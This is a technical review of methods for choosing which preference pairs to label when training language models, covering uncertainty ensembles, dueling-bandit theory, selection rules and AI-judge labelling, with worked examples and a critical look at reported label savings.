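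Both experiments used a reward model as the oracle instead of human annotators. A reward model gives the same answer every time, even for two responses of nearly equal quality. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they count every label as equally expensive. People are slower and less consistent on close calls, so the results probably overstate what such pairs are worth to a developer who pays annotators.

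### When another model finds the difference clear

Guo and colleagues select prompts by *preference variance*, which favours prompts whose responses have clearly different scores, though these scores usually come from a separate reward model. The model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model's scores give a win probability *p* for every pair. Preference variance is the average of (*p* − 0.5)² over all pairs. It is 0 if every comparison is a toss-up, 0.16 if every comparison is 90 to 10, and at most 0.25.

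Since (*p* − 0.5)² equals 0.25 − *p*(1 − *p*), choosing the prompts with the highest preference variance means choosing those with the lowest average Fisher information under the reward model's scores. Yet Guo and colleagues found that models trained on these prompts did better on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, than models trained on random or low-variance prompts. Training on the top 10% of prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, gave better results than training on the full dataset. The UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4, although Guo and colleagues describe them as human annotations.

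This result is compatible with the case for close calls. A large gap in a separate reward model's scores suggests that one response is clearly better, but does not show that the model being trained ranks the two correctly. The most useful pair may be one that the model scores almost equally but the annotator can judge easily, as with drug doses that a pharmacist recognises at once. A developer could combine preference variance, which helps find pairs that are easy to judge, with small implicit gaps, which help find pairs the model has not yet learned to rank. This requires a usable reward model first, and Guo and colleagues report that models of 1 and 3 billion parameters were good enough.

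The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. It sets an upper limit on the size of a prompt's DPO gradient, proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. The variance has to fall eightfold to halve the limit, and a high limit does not guarantee a large gradient. When the scores come from a separate reward model, the limit includes an error term for how far those scores differ from the implicit rewards. Early in training the implicit rewards are all close to zero, so this term can be large, and a prompt with low preference variance may still produce a large update.

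### Choosing pairs that differ from earlier ones

TheuPdate's size depends on more than the gradient weight. The weight multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log probabilities, which is almost zero if the responses are nearly identical. Selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps risks collecting such pairs, because identical responses have a gap of zero.

Selecting pairs with large gaps avoids this problem. Early in training, the implicit reward gap is roughly β times the inner product of the gradient difference and the change in the model's parameters so far. A large gap therefore suggests a large gradient difference, which justifies Muldrew's rule without relying on confident errors. However, the rule favours directions in which training has already moved the model, so it may miss what the earlier labels did not cover.

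ActiveDPO, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses the gradient difference directly. If *d* is the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards, the score is

$$s = \sqrt{d^\top V^{-1} d}$$

The matrix *V* sums *dd*<sup>⊤</sup> over the pairs already selected, plus a small constant term in the theoretical version. Suppose the gradients have only two directions, the constant term is 1, and the nine pairs selected so far all have a *d* of length 1 in the first direction. Another such pair scores 0.32, while a pair whose *d* has length 1 in the second direction scores 1. The method updates *V* after every choice, so the pairs within a batch also differ from each other.

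A language model has billions of parameters, so its full gradients are too large to store. Lin and colleagues instead compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because the magnitude varies with the length of the response. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the unscaled score favours short or long responses, but scaling improved results on long-form questions and made little difference on summaries.

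Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, choosing 50 pairs a round from 3,000. It generally produced responses with higher average rewards than random selection, Muldrew's method and an earlier method based on a linear reward. The same kind of reward model, trained on human labels, both labelled the pairs and scored the responses. Lin and colleagues note that the selection method tends to matter less for larger models. The supporting theory covers wide, fully connected networks and has not been proven to extend to language models.

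Another of their experiments supports computing scores from the model being trained. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different data, then trained both on the same three preference datasets. The same dataset produced the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. A fixed list of "informative" pairs may therefore suit one model but not another.

ActiveDPO's score rewards variety but ignores whether the winner is already predictable. Shen and colleagues include both considerations, using methods from experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take. They apply these methods to the last layer of a reward model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. The Fisher information about those weights is the matrix

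$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is now the difference between the features of the two responses in pair *i*. A *D-optimal* design chooses the batch with the largest determinant of this matrix. With two independent features and ten close calls of equal size, five labels on each feature give a determinant of 1.56, while a split of nine and one gives 0.56. If all ten concern the same feature, the determinant is zero.

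The formula also shows why moderate gaps can be best. If two responses differ in only one feature, a larger gap makes the label more informative about that feature's weight but also makes the winner more predictable. The information is then proportional to the squared gap times *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.20 at a gap of 1, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.28 at a gap of 4. The most informative pair is therefore one in which the stronger response wins 92% of the time.

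Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using features from three language models and open reward models as oracles. The rules included one that chose only close calls and another that chose only the largest gaps. D-optimal selection ranked test responses more accurately than the other rules, gave steadier results over five seeds, and picked better answers from 500 candidates. Shen and colleagues call the close-call rule "entropy" and attribute it to Muldrew and colleagues, but it measures uncertainty about the label, not about the response. These experiments trained only reward models, so they do not show how much a language model would improve.

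### Stopping once the winner is clear

D-optimal design aims to estimate all the reward model's weights well. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is the wrong goal for predicting which response people prefer. They make the same objection to *G-optimal* design, which reduces the largest uncertainty about any single pair. Both designs depend on the width of the confidence interval for each reward gap, but not on where the interval lies.

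Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3, with a margin of error of 2. The interval runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is clear. Another pair has an estimated gap of 0.2, with a margin of 0.5. Its interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either response could be better. G-optimal design would label the first pair because its margin is wider, even though its winner is already clear.

Zhao and Jun's greedy rule scores each pair by its margin of error minus the size of its estimated gap. The two pairs score −1 and 0.3, so the rule picks the second, which is still unresolved. It favours pairs with small estimated gaps while they remain uncertain, and turns to other pairs once the interval no longer includes zero.

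Their theoretical example has *d* unrelated pairs. One has a small gap, ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. G-optimal selection keeps labelling every pair until it has resolved the hardest, which takes on the order of *d*/ε² labels. The greedy rule drops each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Real pairs share features, so a label on one helps resolve others, and the saving would usually be smaller.

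Their objection applies less to Shen's version of D-optimal design, since the factor *p*(1 − *p*) already reduces the value of pairs with large estimated gaps. But that factor doesn't depend on the margin of error, so it is the same for two pairs with an estimated gap of 1 even if one margin is 0.3, which settles the winner, and the other is 3, which does not.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's human preference data, training a linear reward model on features from Gemma 2. Theirs is one of the few tests with labels from people. Over 50 runs, the model trained on pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than models trained using five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early but improved little later, while choosing pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and caught up. The model trained with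 the greedy rule also picked better responses from sets of eight, according to two reward models used as judges, although some of the confidence intervals for its advantage included zero.

Always choosing the smallest gap did much worse than random selection in a test on artificial data. Of the 100 pairs, 40 had small gaps and differed along the same feature direction. The smallest-gap rule used most of its labels on these, so the model learned too little about the other features and left many easy pairs unresolved.

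Even with a better selection rule, working out which of two nearly tied responses is better can be a poor use of money. If no other pair provides evidence, distinguishing a reward gap of 0.1 from zero by two standard errors takes about 1,600 labels, compared with about 20 for a gap of 1. Yet a model that gets the closer pair wrong loses almost nothing in quality. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not only find the best one, but they leave open how much better rankings improve the language model trained on them. A developer could set a minimum gap and stop paying for labels on pairs that appear to fall below it.

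The greedy rule also needs a reliable margin of error for every pair. For a linear reward model, a formula gives this margin. A full language model has no formula as simple, so researchers often estimate its uncertainty from how much the models in an ensemble disagree.

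## The case for selecting pairs: estimating what the reward model does not know

A reward model may give response A a 50% chance of beating response B because the two are equally good, or because it was trained on too few labels to tell them apart. More labels help only in the second case, but the predicted probability is the same in both. An ensemble of reward models can distinguish the two cases. If ten models all predict 50%, another label will change little. If five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but at least five of the models are badly wrong, and a few labels would show which.

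This disagreement measures *reward uncertainty*. It takes more computation than a reward gap, but the largest reported savings from active selection come from methods that use it.

### Preference labelling as a dueling bandit

The theory behind these methods comes from a problem about slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler wants to find the machine that pays best but must pay for every pull. In a *dueling bandit*, the gambler pulls two machines at once and learns only which paid more. A *contextual* dueling bandit adds information that changes from round to round and affects which machine is best. In preference labelling, the prompt is the context and the possible responses are the machines. The learner picks two responses and sees which one the labeller prefers, but not their scores or the gap between them.

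Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, judge a learner by two totals. *Regret* adds up how far its responses fall short of the best ones:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r^*(x_t) - r(x_t, y_t^1)\big]$$

Here *r\*(x<sub>t</sub>)* is the highest possible reward for the prompt in round *t*, and *y<sub>t</sub><sup>1</sup>* is the first response in the pair. The second response does not count towards regret, because a user who sees several responses will take the best one. *Query complexity* is the number of rounds in which the learner requests a label. A learner that sees 1,000 prompts, falls 0.2 short of the highest possible reward on 100 of them and requests 150 labels has a regret of 20 and a query complexity of 150.

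Their algorithm assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of *d* known features of the prompt and response. Only the weights are unknown. For each prompt, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. Estimate the weights from the labels collected so far.
2. Draw one response at random as a baseline, then find the response with the largest optimistic gap over it, which is the estimated gap plus a margin for uncertainty.
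3. Measure the uncertainty of that gap. If it is below a threshold, Γ, go to the next prompt without a label.
4. Otherwise, draw a response from the current policy, request a label comparing it with the baseline, and update the policy.

The uncertainty measure in step 3 has the same form as ActiveDPO's score. ActiveDPO uses its score to rank pairs, whereas Ji and colleagues use theirs as a cut-off, so the number of labels they collect depends on how uncertain the learner still is.

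They prove that, with high probability, regret is at most of the order of *d*²/Δ and the number of labels at most of the order of *d*²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. Neither limit grows with the number of prompts, so the learner must eventually stop requesting labels. The limit on labels follows roughly from the fact that the squared uncertainties of all the labelled pairs add up to at most about *d*, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each pair contributes about Γ², the learner can label about *d*/Γ² pairs, and setting Γ to Δ/√*d* gives *d*²/Δ².

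The result improves on an earlier limit by Sekhari and colleagues, which grew with the number of possible responses and so was astronomically large for text, but it is still too loose to reassure a developer. Ji and colleagues note that the smallest reward gap in UltraFeedback is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 10, or 0.05 if rewards run from 0 to 1. With ten features, *d*²/Δ² is then 40,000. With 4,096 features, the width of the last layer in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it is 6.7 billion. The algorithm might need far fewer labels in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that. The threshold also depends on Δ, which a developer does not know in advance.

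### A practical version for language models

For language models, Ji and colleagues use a simpler method called ADPO. It requests a label only if the implicit reward gap is below a threshold. Otherwise, it trains on the winner the model predicts, called a *pseudo-label*. The implicit gap comes from a single model, so it does not show whether the two responses are closely matched or the model lacks knowledge. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover this version.

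In a test on a fine-tuned Mistral model, ADPO used labels for 16,000 of UltraFeedback's 62,000 pairs and averaged 65.9 on three multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 62.8 for ordinary DPO with every label. ADPO did slightly worse than DPO on two benchmarks of open-ended answers judged by GPT-4 models, with a score of 7.20 against 7.41 on MT-Bench and a length-adjusted win rate of 12.7% against 13.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

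Pseudo-labels brought most of the gain on the multiple-choice tests, even though only 76% of them matched the dataset's labels. Without them, the method averaged 62.9 with 34,000 labels, level with ordinary DPO, which used 62,000. However, DPO's accuracy levelled off after about 30,000 labels on one benchmark, 20,000 on another and 15,000 on the third. A random half of the dataset might therefore have done as well as the selected half, but Ji and colleagues report no separate run on a random half.

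### Choosing the prompt as well as the responses

Ji's learner takes prompts as they arrive. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, also let the learner choose the prompt. They don't count mistakes made during training, and try to limit how far the final model falls short on its worst prompt.

They give each response a *Borda score*, the probability that it beats a randomly drawn response to the same prompt. The learner estimates an upper and a lower confidence limit for every score, and the acquisition function compares the best of each:

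$$\alpha(x) = \max_{y}\, \overline{f}(x, y) - \max_{y}\, \underline{f}(x, y)$$

where the bars mark the upper and lower limits. Take a prompt with two responses whose scores lie between 0.80 and 0.85 and between 0.10 and 0.60. Its value is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. A second prompt has responses with ranges of 0.40 to 0.70 and 0.45 to 0.65, so its value is 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The learner chooses the second prompt, although the first contains the response with the widest range, because that response cannot be the best one. It then requests a label on the response with the highest upper limit, paired with a random one.

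If the reward and Borda scores are linear in *d* features, the shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to *d* log *T*/√*T*, where *T* is the number of labels, so halving it takes more than four times as many labels. The proof draws the random opponent from all possible responses, which makes little sense for text because almost any sentence beats a random string of words. For language models, Mehta and colleagues instead draw the opponents from a fine-tuned model. They estimate the confidence limits by running the network repeatedly with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of it, and measuring how much the response probabilities vary.

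Mehta and colleagues compared this version with random selection in eight experiments, using GPT-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The prompts included Reddit posts, requests for haiku and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. GPT-4o-mini was the simulated oracle, and GPT-4o judged the results. On the datasets other than *Jeopardy!*, active selection gave higher win rates against the starting model, mainly late in training. They report an improvement of over 13% relative to the baselines, but describe the results as somewhat noisy and could do only a few repeated runs. In the *Jeopardy!* experiments, the aim was for the model to give no answer when its answer would be wrong. It did this more often with active selection, but rarely with either method.

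Ji and colleagues included Mehta's method in their tests. With 28,000 labels, it averaged 63.3 on the multiple-choice benchmarks, slightly above ordinary DPO with 62,000. On MT-Bench it scored 6.64, well below DPO's 7.41. Ji's team may not have tuned the method as well as its inventors would have, but the mixed result is a reason for caution about the 13%.

### An ensemble of small heads

Dropout runs the language model several times for each response, while an *epistemic neural network* usually needs only one run. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The network takes a prompt, a response and an extra input, *z*, and gives a different plausible reward for each value of *z*. If the rewards for a response vary widely, the existing labels are not enough to determine how good it is.

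The usual design is an ensemble in which each value of *z* selects one member. Training 100 separate copies of a large language model would take far too much computation, so the members share one. The shared model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each member is a small network, or *head*, that turns those numbers into a score. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) used 100 members on a 9-billion-parameter model, which added less than 5% to the number of parameters.

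All the heads learn from the same labels, so something has to keep them from becoming identical. Asghari and colleagues built each of the 100 heads by adding the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The trained network learns to compensate for the random one on pairs similar to labelled ones, so the heads agree there. It has not learned to do this on unfamiliar pairs, so the heads give them different scores.

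However, the heads can only disagree about differences that the shared model represents. If the shared model gives almost the same numbers for a correct drug dose and a wrong one, every head will give the two responses nearly the same score. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty would then be low for a pair that a pharmacist could settle at once. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

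### Four ways to use the disagreement

An ensemble measures uncertainty, but a developer still needs a rule for turning it into a choice of pair. Researchers have tested four such rules on preference data:

- **Infomax** chooses the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the members.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks a member at random and takes its highest-scoring response, then does the same again to get the second response. If both draws give the same response, it repeats the second draw.
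- **Double reverse Thompson sampling** also uses two random draws, but takes the highest-scoring response from one and the lowest-scoring response from the other.
- **DeltaUCB** gives each response an upper and a lower limit, a set number of standard deviations from its mean score. It chooses the pair with the highest win probability when the first response is at its upper limit and the second at its lower limit.

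A small example shows how they differ. Two ensemble members score three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| C | −3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into win probabilities:

| Comparison | Member 1 | Member 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
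| A beats B | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| A beats C | 99% | 62% | 37 points |
| B beats C | 99% | 73% | 26 points |

Infomax picks A and C, the pair on which the members' predictions differ most. Double Thompson sampling can pick only A and B, since one member ranks A first and the other ranks B first. Double reverse Thompson sampling always includes C, which both members rank last, and pairs it with A or B. DeltaUCB, with limits one standard deviation from the mean, also pairs C with A or B. A and B both have an upper limit of 2 and C has a lower limit of −3, so in the most favourable case either has a 99% chance of beating C.

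The label on A and C would help show whether C is slightly or much worse than A. It would not help the developer decide which response the model should give, because C is worse either way. The label on A and B would directly help with that decision. But C's score still matters if the developer wants a reward model that can rank every response, or plans to use C as an example of what to avoid.

Infomax and the two reverse rules choose C for different reasons. If the second member also scored C at −3, the members would agree that C is poor, and Infomax would switch to A and B. Double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB would still choose C because they favour pairs with a clear difference in quality, even if the winner is no longer in doubt.

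### Double Thompson sampling on a frozen model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google DeepMind paper, compared infomax and double Thompson sampling with two rules that do not use uncertainty. *Passive exploration* picks two of the language model's responses at random for labelling. *Boltzmann exploration* uses a single reward model and favours responses with high predicted scores.

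Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the rules that use a reward model chose two of them for labelling. The simulated oracle was a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences. After every 32 labels, Dwaracherla and colleagues updated the learner's reward model, which was an ensemble of ten heads for the uncertainty-based rules. They never changed Gemini Nano itself. To measure progress, they had the learner's reward model pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the simulated oracle compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

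Double Thompson sampling gave the highest win rate and matched the result of passive exploration with 30,000 labels using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting labels for responses that were already unlikely to be the best. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that used only a single reward estimate.

One prompt illustrates how uncertainty can correct an error. The simulated oracle preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration ended up favouring the second. The ensemble trained with double Thompson sampling also favoured the second at times, but its range of predictions still included the possibility that the first was better, and after 40,000 labels it favoured the first.

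Unlike the reward models in some earlier experiments, this simulated oracle gave inconsistent labels. When it labelled the same pair twice, the labels matched only 62% of the time, about as often as two people would agree if each were right 75% of the time. The tenfold saving therefore does not depend on noise-free labels, although the estimate assumes that every label costs the same.

The figure does not apply directly to ordinary RLHF, for two reasons. The language model never learned from the labels, so the experiment tested how well a reward model could pick from existing responses. Each method also kept only its latest 3,200 labels for further training. By the time passive exploration had collected 30,000, it had discarded almost nine-tenths of them, which may have made additional random labels look less useful than they are.

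### Selection while the language model learns

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* removes the first limitation by training the language model too. Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. Each prompt received one label, from a simulated oracle based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. They compared four methods:

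| Method | Source of the responses | Pair chosen for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Random |
| Periodic RLHF | Model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online RLHF | Model updated after every 64 labels | Two chosen at random from 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | Model updated after every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the most disagreement among 100 heads |

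The last method uses an infomax-type rule, choosing the pair with the greatest variance in predicted win probability. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

The paper does not test double Thompson sampling, so it does not overturn the 2024 result. Experimental changes may explain why infomax worked well. Gemini Nano kept producing the same kinds of poor response because it never learned, whereas the Gemma model should produce fewer of them as training proceeds. The training method also compares the highest-scoring responses with the lowest-scoring ones, so accurate scores for poor responses are useful.

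With continuous updates, performance in earlier online methods rose for a while and then collapsed. The training signal for a response is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so it is positive for likely winners and negative for likely losers. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every signal. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

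With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This measured gain of more than tenfold came only partly from selecting pairs, because the two methods also differ in their source of responses, frequency of updates and training signal. Online RLHF is a much better control, since it uses the same schedule as information-directed exploration and also draws 16 responses. It did better than offline RLHF but worse than information-directed exploration. Asghari and colleagues plot the difference between online RLHF and information-directed exploration but don't calculate how many labels selection alone saved.

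The simulated oracle also answered immediately, whereas vendors offer weekly deliveries. At that rate, the 313 rounds needed to collect 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would take six years. Larger batches would shorten this, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain they would keep.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The paper's most striking figure is a projection. Asghari and colleagues expect one million selected labels to match one billion offline labels, a thousandfold gain. They arrive at it by fitting a curve to each method's win rate, *w*, after *n* labels:

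$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between methods, and a larger *b* means that the win rate approaches 100% faster. Setting the two curves equal shows that the matching number of offline labels grows as a power of the number of selected labels:

$$n_{\text{offline}} \propto n_{\text{selected}}^{\,k}, \qquad k = \frac{b_{\text{selected}}}{b_{\text{offline}}}$$

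The measured and projected figures give an approximate value for *k*. Selected labels rise from 20,000 to 1 million, a factor of 50. The matching offline labels rise from 200,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000. So

$$k = \frac{\log 5000}{\log 50} \approx 2.18, \qquad 10^{2.18} \approx 150$$

Taken at face value, each tenfold increase in selected labels is worth about a 150-fold increase in offline labels.

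Small errors in the fitted curves would change this result greatly. With one million selected labels, the gain would be about 230-fold if *k* were 1.8 and about 3,500-fold if it were 2.5. The experiment has no offline results beyond 200,000 labels, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. It extends the curve for selected labels by only a factor of five, from the experiment's 200,000 prompts.

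The formula also assumes that every method would eventually win 100% of comparisons. Offline RLHF may level off well below that, because all its labels concern responses from the starting model. No number of offline labels would then match the best selected results, and the ratio would be meaningless. Even if the projection is right, a thousandfold gain would largely reflect how little offline RLHF improves with more data. A developer able to buy a billion labels would not collect them all on the responses of one outdated model. Unlike the tenfold gain, which was found in an experiment, the thousandfold gain is a hypothesis about what larger experiments would find.

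### Pairs from thirty different models

Most active learning experiments draw both responses from one model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, instead used 30 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Every model answered every prompt, an ensemble estimated each response's score, and an acquisition function chose two of the 30 responses for labelling. An AI judge then rated both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one.

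Melikidze and colleagues introduced double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB for this pipeline and compared them with three existing bandit rules and four simpler methods, using the prompts from UltraFeedback. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The DPO column is an average over four benchmarks, and the last column shows results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

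| Method | Responses judged per prompt | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's method: best of four with a random other | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin: best and worst of all responses | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen: a large model's response with a small model's | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
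| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward model column as significant. By that standard, all three existing bandit rules did worse than random selection for DPO. For reward models, Infomax roughly matched random selection and the other two did worse. The new rules beat random selection on both measures. More than half of double reverse Thompson sampling's advantage over random selection for DPO came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where it gained 0.259 compared with 0.077 for random selection.

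Double Thompson sampling found high-quality responses, as intended, but a pair of excellent responses from two large models may offer little contrast to learn from. In the 2024 DeepMind experiment, the goal was to find the best response, since the reward model only had to pick one answer from a set. DPO trains on the pair itself, so a clear difference between the two responses can matter more. Guo and colleagues' results with preference variance also suggest this.

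The claim of equal results from one-sixth of the data refers to DPO. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two new rules outperformed models trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection, UltraFeedback's method or the existing bandit rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs, only a third fewer, to match those trained on the complete dataset without active selection. Models trained on pairs from the new rules also learned quickly with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. Random selection did much better with these methods than with DPO, but only on large datasets.

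These savings are in labels, and the pipeline uses more computation to achieve them. It generates 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total, and the judge needs to compare only 120,000 of them. A developer who used AI labels might therefore save little money, while one who paid experts could save much more. In the experiments, Melikidze and colleagues generated and judged all the responses in advance so that they could test many rules on the same material. No people labelled pairs, so the study does not test the savings for a developer who pays experts.

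DeltaQwen produced the highest DPO average in the table without using any labels, which raises a more basic question about what labels contribute. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. This follows the Delta Learning Hypothesis that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. The two new rules may also owe much of their success to pairing a good response with a poor one, where the label often matches the ensemble's prediction. But DeltaQwen's data produced by far the weakest reward model, and its advantage disappeared with IPO and SimPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the data's lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models.

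## The case for labelling at scale with AI judges

Selecting which pairs to label makes sense because human labels are scarce. If a model can label almost as well for a fraction of the price, a developer may do better to label every pair and avoid the ensembles, gradient calculations and delays that selection involves.

The case for AI labelling can hold even if the AI judge is less accurate than a person. At the 2023 prices for short summaries, a human label that is right 75% of the time costs $3.55 per bit of information. An AI label that costs $0.06 and is right 70% of the time supplies 0.12 bits, which works out to $0.51 per bit. Active selection would have to make human labels seven times as informative to match that. At $0.06 per label, an AI judge that is right only 58% of the time would match the human cost per bit.

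Like the earlier prices per bit, these figures hold only if errors are independent. If a judge always favours longer answers, training on more of its labels only strengthens that preference in the model. A 2026 statistical survey, which shares the title *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Lambert's book, describes AI labelling as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a model does. The survey's main questions are how closely these probabilities match and how the difference affects the trained model. Answering them requires experiments in which people judge models trained on AI labels.

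### Written principles instead of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using any human labels of harm. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles. Under one of them, the better response is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

Training has two stages. In the first, a model that was trained only to be helpful responds to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. It criticises its response according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, repeating the process to produce four revisions. The developers then fine-tune a pre-trained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt. A feedback model receives them as options A and B in a multiple-choice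 question with one of the principles, and the probabilities it gives to the options become the label.

An AI label can record the feedback model's uncertainty. If the model gives response A a 0.7 probability of being better than response B, the training targets are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than recording only the winner. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant's responses became more extreme. They got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

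The final dataset combined 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so AI supplied 57% of the labels. Crowdworkers conversed with an assistant trained on this data and one trained entirely on human labels, and compared the two. They found the first less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. It also almost never evaded a question, whereas the second often gave stock refusals.

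The comparison was biased towards the AI labels, however, because the human harm labels came from an earlier project in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion if both were equally harmless, which penalised the evasiveness that a model trained on the human labels had learned. A fair test would need human labels collected under the new instructions. The cost of collecting them is part of the case for AI labels, since a developer who changes a principle can relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone.

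### AI feedback against human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports a more direct test. Researchers at Google had PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose model, label preference pairs that humans had already labelled. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a small PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators ranked the trained models' summaries and their replies on the helpfulness task, and rated replies to harmful prompts as harmless or harmful.

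| Result according to human evaluators | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless replies | 88% | 76% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% |

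In direct comparisons with the model trained on human labels, the model trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%. If the roughly 2,000 rated examples were split evenly over the three tasks, each win rate would have a margin of error of about 2 to 4 points. The two models therefore performed about equally well, though either could have a small advantage. Correcting for length, which estimates the win rate for responses of equal length, removes more than half of both methods' lead over the baseline on summaries.

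The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels, at 74% versus 79% on summaries and 68% versus 76% on helpful dialogue. Yet the language models trained with the two kinds of reward model did equally well. Part of the accuracy gap may be due to the human training labels coming from the same source as the test labels. A reward model may also be good enough to guide training even if it often disagrees with annotators on individual pairs.

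At 2023 prices, labelling the summarisation dataset's 92,000 comparisons would cost about $62,000 with human labellers and $5,500 with GPT-4. If the results matched, the saving would be large. But the strongest version of the argument is that a developer should spend the savings on many more AI labels. The experiment did not test whether that would produce a better model, because it used the same number of human and AI labels.

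The 2026 survey still cites this work as its evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback. The tasks were short summaries and everyday dialogue, so the result is weak evidence about long technical answers. Newer studies have often compared other things. The two discussed below, from 2025 and 2026, compare automatic sources of preference data with each other and include no model trained on human labels.

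### Many models and one judge

An AI judge can also score responses from many models. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and gave each to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored the four responses together, from 1 to 5, for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written description of each score and had to explain its ratings. The dataset contains 340,025 preference pairs. Paying people to label that many pairs would have cost about $228,000, even at the price for short summaries.

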